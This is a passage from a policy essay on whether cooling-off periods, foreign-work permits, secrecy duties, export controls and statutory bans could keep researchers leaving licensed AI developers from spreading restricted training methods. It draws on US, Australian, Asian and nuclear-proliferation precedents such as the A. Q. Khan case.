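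Staff learn about these limits before they take a designated post, and must sign an agreement to report later foreign jobs. When Congress added the permanent bar, it exempted people who had left their posts before the new regulations took effect and gave the rest between 30 and 60 days to opt out by giving up their posts.

### Australia's permits for foreign work

In October 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that as many as 30 former British military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces. According to the law firm Thomson Geer's *Legislative update strengthening Australia’s defence framework*, reports that former Australian personnel might have received similar approaches led to a government review and then new legislation. A pilot can teach how Western air forces fight without handing over any documents. Australia's Department of Defence justifies the law on the grounds that other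 countries want the skills its personnel learned.

Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* requires former defence staff, unless exempt, to get a permit before doing any work for a foreign military or government body. The requirement covers unpaid work, and "government body" includes local councils and companies that a foreign government controls. Unlike the American law, the Act does not require the work to have any connection with security. Working without a required permit carries up to 20 years in prison. Exemptions include humanitarian work and official duties for the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

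The Act also applies to people who left defence before it passed. Those already in foreign jobs had three months to apply for a permit.

A separate offence covers Australian citizens and permanent residents who never worked in defence. They need a permit only to train a foreign military or government body in military tactics, techniques or procedures, or in controlled military technology. The Act restricts a wider range of work by former defence staff.

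Whether someone needs a permit can depend on which country benefits from the work, not just on the employer's nationality. Peter West, the department's chief security officer, told Naval Technology that a person employed by Boeing to give flight training for the Indian government would need one because India would benefit.

The minister must refuse a permit if he reasonably believes that the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. He must consider the applicant's old role, the information they saw and the new job. A permit can carry conditions and lasts up to three years. An applicant who is refused can seek a review, if necessary from a tribunal, but the minister can withhold any reasons that are secret. The American directive allowed no appeal against the refusal of a waiver.

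The department's *SAMS consultation paper* says the law is not intended to limit foreign work as such, and West expected most applications to raise no issue. A ministerial list exempts people after one, five or ten years, depending on their former job, according to *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets* (2024) by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Department of Veterans’ Affairs' *Thinking about working overseas?* says certain work with the United States, Britain, Canada or New Zealand may not need a permit.

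The list has been hard to keep accurate. In August 2024, the month the offences took effect, the *Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024) cut the period for one job from ten years to one and raised it for another from one year to five. In July 2026 the department proposed more changes in *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2026), including some that only corrected job titles, such as replacing "Signals Operator" with "Signals Operator – Signals" for one air intelligence role. Job titles would be less useful to an AI regulator, because some AI companies call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". The regulator would probably have to classify people by project instead.

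### What audits have found

Neither government appears to have published how many people have sought these permits and waivers, or how many it has refused. American agencies must notify congressional committees of waivers every quarter, and the Director of National Intelligence must report each year on former staff in foreign posts, but the totals do not seem to be public. No prosecutions under either law seem to have been made public either. *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (West, 2024) describes weekly briefings for industry in the scheme's first four months but gives no application numbers. An independent review of the Australian system is due to start in 2029, after five years of operation.

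The domestic rules have a longer record, but for decades the government did not know how well people followed them. In the 1980s, some former defence staff had to report their jobs with contractors. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found that only about 30% of those who should have reported had done so (1,450 of 4,900). A second *DOD Revolving Door* report the next year found that the law had kept few people from taking contractor jobs, and that contractors had not reported everyone they hired. In 1996, Congress repealed the reporting requirements and introduced the one-year bar on pay.

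GAO estimated in its 2008 study *Defense Contracting* that at least 422 former officials could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen. It did not treat these as violations, since such work is often legal. By 2016 the Defense Department had a database of the ethics letters that some officials need before they can accept pay from a contractor. Government Executive's *The Pentagon Isn’t Tracking if Former Employees Violate Revolving Door Laws* (2016) reports that the database's records were too poor for auditors to produce the reliable figures that the law required.

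For its 2021 report, GAO matched personnel files with tax records and found 1,718 recently departed senior and acquisition officials at 14 large contractors. Ten of the companies supplied their own lists, which totalled 816 people, while GAO counted 1,149 at the same ten. GAO could not reconcile the figures because the law restricts the use of tax records. No law required contractors to track former department employees, and some acknowledged that their personnel systems did not identify them.

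GAO counted only a few reported violations by former defence personnel over the previous decade. One former Air Force captain received two consecutive three-year terms of probation after he sought government business for his new employer, although he had been told in an ethics letter that this would break the rules. In another case, the inspector general found that a product manager had concealed job talks with Amazon, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The inspector general keeps no count of alleged or confirmed violations. The low number of reported cases could mean that most people follow the rules or that violations go unnoticed.

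A regulator would have far fewer AI researchers to watch. If licensed developers employed 1,500 researchers and a tenth left each year, the regulator would have to follow about three new leavers a week. It could compare the developers' staff lists with tax records, as GAO did, if the law allowed it. The tax records might miss a founder who took no salary or a researcher paid abroad by a foreign company, and they would not show what anyone was working on.

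### Lobbying rules and the four departures

A rule modelled on section 207 would forbid former staff of a licensed developer to approach the AI regulator on behalf of a new employer. The founder could continue his efficiency project as long as a colleague dealt with the regulator. The rule would hardly affect the academic or the emigrant, but it could seriously hinder the evaluator, because presenting test results to officials who decide what to do about a model is an important part of her job.

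A version of the one-year bar on pay might be more useful. Suppose a manager at a licensed developer approves a $50 million supply of chips for a startup that does restricted research, and then joins the startup. A rule like section 2104 would stop him from taking its pay for a year. That would make it harder for a developer to finance an outside company and then send its own managers to run it. It would not restrict the researchers, because they do not approve such deals.

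### Foreign-work rules and the four departures

These rules could stop the emigrant only in some cases. Under a copy of section 3073a, the government would have to show that a foreign state directed or largely financed his new employer, and that his work related to national security. He could reply that he had joined a private company to make its chatbot cheaper to train. The same method would also help train a military model, so a legislature that wanted to restrict work on training efficiency would do better to name it in the statute. The Australian wording would not require a link to security, but he could still join a private developer that did no work for a foreign government.

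A rule copied from section 3073a could cover the founder even if he stayed in his home country, provided a foreign sovereign wealth fund supplied most of his money and his work related to security. He could start at once if his investors were American. The academic could also start at once at an American university. If she moved to a state university abroad, the Australian rule might apply to her because the university could count as a government body.

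The evaluator's case could again be the most inconvenient. A copy of the American law could keep her from working at Britain's AI Security Institute for 30 months without a waiver, because the institute, which tests models for security risks, is a government body. Under the Australian system, she might not need a permit to work with Britain, and if she did, she could apply for one.

If a government required permits for domestic jobs as well, officials could refuse the founder and approve the evaluator, but the evaluator would still have to wait for their answer. The American directive originally set targets of 60 days for an agency's recommendation and another 60 for the decision, and a small organisation might not hold a job open for four months. Neither country's law requires permits for domestic jobs. A former American codebreaker can open a security company in Maryland the week after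 she resigns, and section 3073a applies only if a foreign government becomes involved.

### Public posts and private jobs

The foreign-work laws limit the use of skill, but they are a weaker precedent for AI researchers because most of those researchers took private jobs and learned their employers' secrets. Former intelligence officers had accepted a government post and a clearance, and the secrets they learned were the government's.

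A licence could apply some of the procedure for intelligence staff to new hires at an AI developer. The developer would designate certain research posts, explain the post-employment restrictions in writing and let candidates refuse. The procedure would be much less effective for people already in those posts. An intelligence officer who opted out before the permanent bar took effect was free of it, and an AI researcher who did the same would leave with the knowledge the government wanted to control.

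Australia avoided that problem by applying its law to everyone who had ever held a relevant post, but all of them had worked for the state. The offence that covers other Australians applies regardless of past employment. It restricts providing a particular kind of training to particular recipients, so it is closer to a control on assistance than to a cooling-off period.

### Six, twelve or thirty months

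At the pace of shared progress used earlier, a thirty-month wait would last longer than the founder's tenfold saving, while a six-month wait would only cut it by about half. But a wait also delays the startup, whether or not the founder's knowledge loses its value.

The startup in the earlier example causes leakage of 2%, 8% and 20% in its first three years. If it then continues at 20% a year, its leakage adds up to the totals in the table, which are percentages of one year's work before the rule.

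| Wait before starting | Total after three years | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% |
| Six months | 20% | 60% |
| Twelve months | 10% | 50% |
| Thirty months | 1% | 20% |

A six-month cooling-off period would be useful if the government needed a short pause, for example to prepare a rule that also covered startups. A thirty-month period would remove nearly all of the startup's output over three years and most of it over five. The effect might be larger still, because few investors would wait two and a half years for a founder to start, and he might settle into another field. Some former DeepMind staff lost offers over much shorter waits.

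The figures in the table apply only if nobody starts the company before the founder can join. If the law restricted only his own work, he could introduce investors to a team of newcomers on the day he resigned and join them when the restriction ended. The startup would go without his experience for 30 months, but it would lose less than the table indicates.

A legislature would also have to decide when the restriction period starts. Under section 3073a, it starts on the day a person leaves the designated post, even if she stays at the agency. Copying that into a research rule would be a serious mistake. The rule would close the restricted projects at every licensed developer, so everyone who had worked on them would leave a designated post at about the same time. The founder and the rest of his team could spend the next 30 months improving their employer's products on full pay, then resign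 and start the company the next day. Starting the period on the day a person leaves the developer would prevent this, but it would also give anyone who expected the law a reason to resign before it took effect, unless the legislature followed Australia and included people who had already left.

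## Secrecy and assistance rules in nuclear and classified work

A cooling-off period ends after a few months or years, but people who have worked with nuclear or classified secrets keep some duties for life. They may be barred from disclosing secrets, assisting certain recipients, or both, and a person can break one duty without breaking the other.

A retired uranium-plant engineer who tells an American neighbour how a secret bearing works breaks his duty not to disclose but helps no foreign programme. If he listens to a machine in a foreign plant and says it is out of balance, he has assisted the plant, though he may have revealed no secret. In AI, a secrecy duty could cover a founder's formula but would hardly cover his sense of when training is about to collapse. An assistance duty could cover both, but only if the law names the people he is helping.

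### Information that is secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but American nuclear information can be secret without that step. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has removed from the category. An idea can therefore be Restricted Data as soon as somebody has it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

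In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power on a private invention, classifying parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, was developing with an American partner. Work on the method continued under security rules.

Anyone who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect, the maximum is ten years. Current and former government staff and contractors commit a separate offence if they disclose the data to any unauthorised person, whatever their motive, but the only penalty is a fine of up to $12,500.

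Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, including research outside government. They also describe how, around 1940, before the Act, physicists in the United States agreed to withhold some results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the American result may have delayed them by years. But the basic discoveries behind the bomb had already been published, as have most of the methods behind today's language models.

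### A promise that outlasts the job

People with access to classified information also sign agreements with the government. The standard American form covers contractors as well as officials, and applies while they have access and "at all times thereafter". Intelligence staff usually also promise to submit their writing for review before they publish it.

When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, he agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him to give the government all his profits from the book, because he had breached the trust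 placed in him by skipping the review. It reasoned that a former officer might misjudge which information was safe to publish.

A government could require researchers at licensed developers to sign a similar agreement. Like an employer's confidentiality agreement, it would probably work better against the academic than against the founder, who has no reason to publish. Snepp's book embarrassed his old employer, and his case suggests that the evaluator might run into trouble if she had to submit her criticism of a developer for review. Officials could take months to read it, even if they eventually approved every word.

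### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office lets defence agencies review patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agencies can renew it repeatedly. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force. Anyone who knowingly violates an order can be imprisoned for up to two years. Inventors who comply can ask for compensation.

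Patent secrecy orders can apply to inventions that the government did not fund. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined this power alongside Restricted Data and public research on cryptography. But an inventor comes to the government's attention by applying for a patent, and a founder can keep his training method as a trade secret instead. If he did file, an order would restrict what he told other people but would not by itself stop him from running the method on rented chips.

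### Help for foreign nuclear and weapons programmes

The main American control on nuclear assistance is a set of Department of Energy regulations, 10 CFR Part 810. Americans need authorisation to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. The department authorises much civilian work with listed friendly countries in advance and decides other cases individually. The regulations count instruction, training, skills, working knowledge and consulting as assistance, so they can apply to an engineer who takes no documents with him. They exempt information that is already public.

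Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who worked for a Chinese state power company, recruited other American experts to help it design and make reactor components. None of the work openly concerned weapons. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to assist in producing nuclear material abroad without authorisation, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. Prosecutors said the conspiracy had lasted almost 20 years. The case was apparently the first prosecution of its kind, though the law dated from 1954.

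The arms-export rules contain a similar control on *defence services*. An American needs the State Department's approval to help foreigners design, build, repair or use military equipment, or to train foreign forces, whether the help takes place in the United States or abroad. Prosecutors used this law, among others, in the Project Raven case. It applies regardless of who employed the person before, so it covers a self-taught programmer as well as a retired general.

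### Americans in Chinese chip plants

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended limits on assistance to a mostly civilian industry. Its new rule required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and later. The term covered citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. Support included shipping or servicing equipment, even if nothing involved came from the United States.

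Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule, and American toolmakers reportedly withdrew engineers from the memory company YMTC. According to press reports, at least 43 American citizens were senior executives at 16 Chinese chip companies. There seems to be no reliable count of how many people left their jobs, and some of the early withdrawals were precautions. A year later the department exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

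The speed of the response is good evidence that an assistance rule can change behaviour without many prosecutions, at least when large employers have a lot to lose. The rule's effect on Chinese chips is less clear. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could already make a 7-nanometre chip before the rule, and one appeared in a mass-market Huawei phone in August 2023. The withdrawal of engineers may have slowed SMIC or raised its costs, but it did not stop SMIC from making the phone's chip.

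A person can also give up the status that brings them under the rule. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen in 2022, but the company's later filings listed him as Chinese. A foreign researcher without permanent residence is a US person only while in the United States, so she can escape the rule more easily by leaving the country, although separate government controls may still cover technology she takes with her. The rule therefore binds American citizens most firmly, although foreign researchers may find it easiest to leave.

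### Deemed exports at AI companies

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. *Understanding U.S. Deemed Export Rules* (Gamalski, 2025) explains that the rules for military technology and the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses both cover deemed exports, but apply different standards. Permanent residents generally do not count as foreign nationals.

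Export controls can apply to university research. In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from a US Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. Ordinary academic research is usually exempt if the results are open for publication, but Roth's contract restricted the data.

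In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

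Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, doubted the letter's legal basis. The letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the Commerce Department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

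A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In July, however, The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* described Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions. The government had published neither the order nor its withdrawal in the Federal Register, so foreign researchers at other companies could not look up whether they might face similar controls.

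The formal rules have since become narrower. In January 2025 the department had created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code, so it could have missed the founder's training method. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and a rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rule tightened controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The government has therefore gone back to controlling chips and access to them, though it can still send another letter.

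Just Security argues that AI developers still need to manage deemed exports, because a model's answer can be controlled technology. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive information the law controls. The article recommends a plan like those defence contractors use, which restrict access by role, vet people according to the harm they could do, and keep records. AI companies would have to record employees' prompts and the model's answers, because there is no stored file to guard. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Chinese nationals face the greatest difficulty, because the exceptions for partner countries do not cover them and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them licences.

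A strict version could cause the leakage it was meant to prevent. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to figures that Just Security cites, though many of them must be citizens or permanent residents by now. Suppose 60 of the 150 most important researchers in the earlier example needed licences, and a quarter of them moved to developers abroad rather than wait. If those 15 stayed as productive as before, leakage would be 15/150, or 10%, the same as when 50 people left for startups with fewer chips.

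### Limits on specialists in South Korea, Taiwan and China

South Korea's law on strategic industries, in force since 2022, lets companies have key specialists designated and sign contracts limiting those specialists' moves to foreign competitors. A company that fears a leak can ask the government for a designated specialist's travel records. The courts also enforce ordinary non-competes in these industries. A researcher who worked on memory for AI chips at SK hynix had promised not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. He left in July 2022 and then joined the American company Micron. A Seoul court ordered him to stop working there, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. But the order came in early 2024, when only about five months of the two years remained.

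Taiwan amended its laws in 2022 to require some people who work on "national core key technologies" to get permission before travelling to mainland China. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the work, and violators can be fined up to NT$10 million (over $300,000). It applies where the work receives substantial government funding, so it resembles the American funding condition on recombinant DNA more than an industry-wide rule. A separate offence of economic espionage carries up to 12 years in prison.

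China reportedly goes furthest. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says that leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. Officials select founders, researchers, executives and others by their importance to the country. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but rarely by staff at private ones. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that some spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

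Both reports rely on unnamed people, and because both come from Bloomberg, the second does not independently confirm the first. The industry ministry did not respond to either. The rules China has published are narrower. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) says that since 15 September, citizens who break the regulations on importing and exporting technology may be banned from leaving the country. Those rules make the reports more believable, but they penalise a violation, whereas the reports describe an approval that someone needs because of her job.

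China reportedly stops researchers on a list from leaving the country, so it does not have to trace their ideas or read their code after they emigrate. However, ambitious researchers may leave before they become important enough to be listed, or avoid the companies that would put them on the list. The restriction also does little about someone who stays in China and works remotely for a foreign developer.

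### A. Q. Khan

The best-known failure to control a departing specialist involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a private engineering company in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium for power stations.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A power station usually needs 3–5%, and a bomb about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the other, slightly heavier isotope moves towards the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects thousands of them. Their thin rotors must survive great stress for years, so one of the main difficulties was the behaviour of metals, which was Khan's subject.

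Khan had only a limited security clearance, but he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after starting work. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate German documents on the G-2, one of the consortium's most advanced centrifuges. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan, later described seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and being asked to photograph components. Veerman said that when he reported this, his superiors did not want to hear it.

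By October 1975 Khan's questions had made the authorities suspicious enough to have him moved to less sensitive work. In December he went to Pakistan on holiday with his family, and he resigned from there the following March. He had designs for Dutch and German centrifuges, and Pakistan's first two models followed them closely. He also had the names of perhaps a hundred companies that supplied the consortium with metals, pumps, valves and instruments. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not make most of these parts.

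Khan then recruited people he knew. He wrote to Veerman and another former colleague with technical questions. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with him in Delft, shipped him equipment for years. Aziz Khan, an engineer of Pakistani origin in Montreal, helped with electronics. German and Swiss specialists in vacuum technology sold him advice and their companies' products. A Dutch company supplied more than 6,000 special steel tubes for rotors. In Britain, Pakistan's agents bought inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, until a question in Parliament drew attention to the sales and the government added inverters to its control list.

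Dutch law failed at almost every stage. The security rules should have kept Khan out of Almelo, but nobody enforced them, and when he came under suspicion in 1975 he was transferred rather than arrested. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. That claim rests largely on Lubbers's memory. Once Khan was in Pakistan, the government there employed him and did not intend to return him. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years for attempted espionage, based on his letters asking for information rather than on the drawings. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons.

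An assistance control might not have helped either. Khan was a Pakistani citizen working in Pakistan for its government, so Dutch law had little authority over him. It had more authority over Slebos, a Dutch citizen shipping goods from the Netherlands, and a Dutch court convicted him in 1985. But his sentence was light, and he kept trading with Pakistan.

### What Khan's customers could not buy

Pakistan did not produce weapon-grade uranium until the early 1980s, despite having the designs, a list of suppliers and a government willing to pay. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya was the clearest case of a customer that had money but little else. Starting in 1997, his network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and the parts for another 200 to Libya, which also ordered thousands of a better type. By the end of 2003, Libya had run centrifuges only in small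 test groups. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and in December Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

Iraq hired people as well as buying goods for its centrifuge programme. In the late 1980s several German engineers who had worked on the Urenco project at the company MAN helped the programme, and one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, brought secret drawings. With their help Iraq soon had a few working test machines, but it was still trying to obtain enough suitable steel and the equipment to shape it when the 1991 war ended the effort. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

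These cases suggest that nuclear controls worked mainly by restricting goods. Secrecy law did not stop Khan or Schaab from carrying away what they knew, but the programmes they helped still had to buy thousands of precise parts from a few countries, and inspectors could trace or seize the shipments. Each missing part delayed a programme, which gave governments more time to discover it and respond.

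The founder in case (a) needs far less. He remembered enough of his old team's settings to reproduce its method in two days with $14,000 of rented computing power. A shortage of chips could stop him from training a frontier model with the method, as a shortage of rotors delayed Pakistan, but he could still sell the method to someone who had the chips.

### Conditions that made nuclear control workable

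| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Screening | Clearance before access to secrets | Company checks, with no general clearance system |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and the plant to make it | Thousands of chips for a frontier model, few for small experiments |
| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research, at a limited number of sites | Nearly every industry |
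| Time from a known design to a working product | Years | Hours for a small test, months for a frontier model |

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Governments have controlled the material far more successfully than the science. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group outside a government has been widely reported to have them, but secrecy laws are only part of the reason they have not spread further.

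The government could make AI companies a little more like weapons laboratories by requiring clearances for designated posts at licensed developers, though this would cover only current staff. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists help with vetting staff among the forms of cooperation between security agencies and AI companies. California law is an obstacle, because an employer that commissions an outside investigation must tell the candidate and offer them a copy of the report. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

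The government cannot easily reduce the number of civilian uses for AI chips and training methods. An order for 6,000 steel tubes of an unusual specification gives an official good reason to ask questions, but an order for a few hundred hours on rented chips looks like thousands of others. A method for training a dangerous model cheaply might also work for a translation system, so a secrecy rule would deprive many companies of a useful technique.

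AI secrets also stay useful for less time than nuclear secrets did. Nuclear planners valued secrecy that delayed a rival by five years, even if it eventually failed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a rival may have caught up by other means before a court hears a secrecy case.

Khan's history is another reason for caution about the comparison. His employer, FDO, was a private subcontractor in a civilian industry that recruited internationally and where colleagues trusted each other. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory with a fence and a cleared workforce, was much less like an AI company in these respects.

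### The four departures under secrecy and assistance rules

These laws are best suited to researchers who move abroad. A rule modelled on Part 810 or the chipmaking limits could forbid an emigrant to help a foreign developer with training methods, even if he took no files and told no secrets. An American who wants to come home, keep his citizenship and use an American bank has good reasons to obey. The government would have little power to enforce the rule against a foreign national who has returned to his own country, and would have to rely on controls over any technology he took with him.

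The academic can avoid most export controls by publishing, because the controls usually exempt public information and open research. Roth's case would be a warning to her only if she accepted a contract that restricted her results. A law modelled on Restricted Data would be much stricter, since it could make her discovery secret before she wrote it down. The government tried to enforce such a rule against a magazine in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), and courts would be very sceptical of a similar ban on AI papers.

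The evaluator may again be caught by rules meant for other people. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of weapons may produce controlled information, so a foreign evaluator might need a licence, which a Chinese evaluator might have no chance of getting. If the evaluator took a job with a British testing institute, explaining how her old employer's model worked could count as an export.

The founder is the least likely to be affected by assistance controls. Part 810, the defence-services rules and the chipmaking limits all concern help for foreigners or foreign programmes. If he hires 19 American citizens or permanent residents, takes American money and sells only to American customers, rules modelled on these laws would not affect his company. They would apply only if he hired a foreign engineer, opened an office abroad or licensed the method to a foreign developer, and only if the government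 had first put the method on a control list, which it has not done.

A born-secret rule could apply to the founder at home, but it would restrict what he disclosed, not what he researched. The Atomic Energy Act's most serious disclosure offences require that a person intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to expect that result. The founder could argue that he had neither when he told 19 Americans in Palo Alto. A stricter AI law could forbid him to tell anyone without a clearance, which would make a 20-person company almost impossible to run. But if he worked alone, with AI agents to run the experiments, he might have nobody to tell, and the law could stop him only by forbidding the research itself.

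## Whether a state could bar former lab staff from restricted research

A government that wanted to stop the founder from continuing his project at home would have to forbid the research itself, as MIRI's Article VIII would do for everyone. A narrower statute, aimed at people who have left a licensed developer, might read:

> For two years after leaving a licensed developer, a person may not conduct restricted research for anyone else.

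A state law barring former lab staff from restricted research would stop the founder and the academic, and it could reach the emigrant if the legislature applied it abroad. The former employer could not waive it, and California's section 16600 would not void it, because that section deals with contracts.

As written, the sentence covers a developer's receptionist as well as its head of training, but it misses a researcher who works alone for herself. A better draft would cover only people who had access to restricted research in their last two years at the developer. It would also cover work they do for themselves and work they direct AI agents to do. Suppose Congress passes that version and makes a deliberate breach a crime.

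### Congress's power and the definition of the crime

Congress could rely on its power to regulate commerce among the states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing affected a national market. A startup that rents chips and hopes to sell a training method is much more obviously commercial. The academic's experiments are a harder case, but they affect the same market, so the power probably covers them too.

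A federal agency could not impose the bar by itself. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation, because courts will not let agencies decide questions of major importance without clear authority. A state legislature has a general power to make laws, so it would not need to rely on a power to regulate commerce, but its law would lose much of its force once a researcher moved to another state.

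A vaguer definition of restricted research makes a conviction less likely to stand. Courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand or that officials can enforce as they please. MIRI's narrower draft covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing power a model needs, but a researcher often cannot know how much a method will save before testing it.

Congress could instead forbid experiments intended to cut the computing power needed for a given capability by more than, say, 20%. Prosecutors would have to prove what the researcher intended, and the law could let her ask an official for a ruling before she started. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a local law on selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court treated both features as reasons to tolerate some vagueness in a business regulation. But a founder could say he was trying to make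 training more reliable and found the saving by accident.

### The right to an occupation

American courts rarely protect a person's choice of work against economic regulation. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the law might be needless and wasteful, but they required only that the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. Mark and Scher expect a system that requires approval for AI models to face little trouble on this ground.

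The model statute is harsher, because it bars a person from working in her specialty rather than delaying a company's product. But a court would probably uphold it, since she could still do other AI work and the bar ends after two years.

The procedure matters more. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and manager at a private defence contractor, lost his security clearance in 1953, and then his job, on the word of informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such an unfair process. A researcher could likewise deny that she ever had access to restricted research, and the law should give her a hearing where she can see and answer the evidence. If the evidence came from her old employer's secret project records, the government would have to decide how much to show her.

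### Staff who are already there

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were legal when people did them. The model statute punishes only experiments run after it takes effect, so it could probably cover someone who had already resigned. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on felons practising medicine, even for a man convicted before the law was passed.

Lawyers for former lab staff would cite *Ex parte Garland* (1867). In January 1865, Congress required lawyers in federal courts to swear that they had never supported the Confederacy. Augustus Garland, a former Confederate senator with a presidential pardon, could not truthfully do so. The Supreme Court struck down the oath because it punished a group for past conduct, without trial, by excluding its members from their profession. The government would reply that working for a licensed developer was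 never an offence, and that the ban is meant to prevent future research. That reply seems right, though legislators could weaken it by calling the former staff traitors during the debate.

Congress would also have to state clearly that the law covers people who have already left. In *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012), a permanent resident had admitted to a crime in 1994, and the Supreme Court refused to apply a 1996 travel restriction to him because Congress had not clearly said that it covered earlier crimes.

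### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but courts have generally not treated the chance to do a particular job as property. The government has also closed businesses without paying. In 1942 it ordered non-essential gold mines to shut so that their miners and machinery could be used for war work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. A founder who had to delay his startup for two years would have a weaker claim than a mine owner, since he might not yet own anything.

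Congress could pay anyway, which would make the law fairer and reduce the incentive to break it. If the statute covered 150 researchers and a tenth left each year, about 30 would be barred at any time. Paying each $500,000 a year would cost $15 million a year. If it covered all 1,500 researchers at licensed developers, the annual cost would be $150 million. But some researchers might resign to collect the money, so the law would have to limit payment to people who had turned down a real offer of restricted work.

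### Bernstein's encryption code

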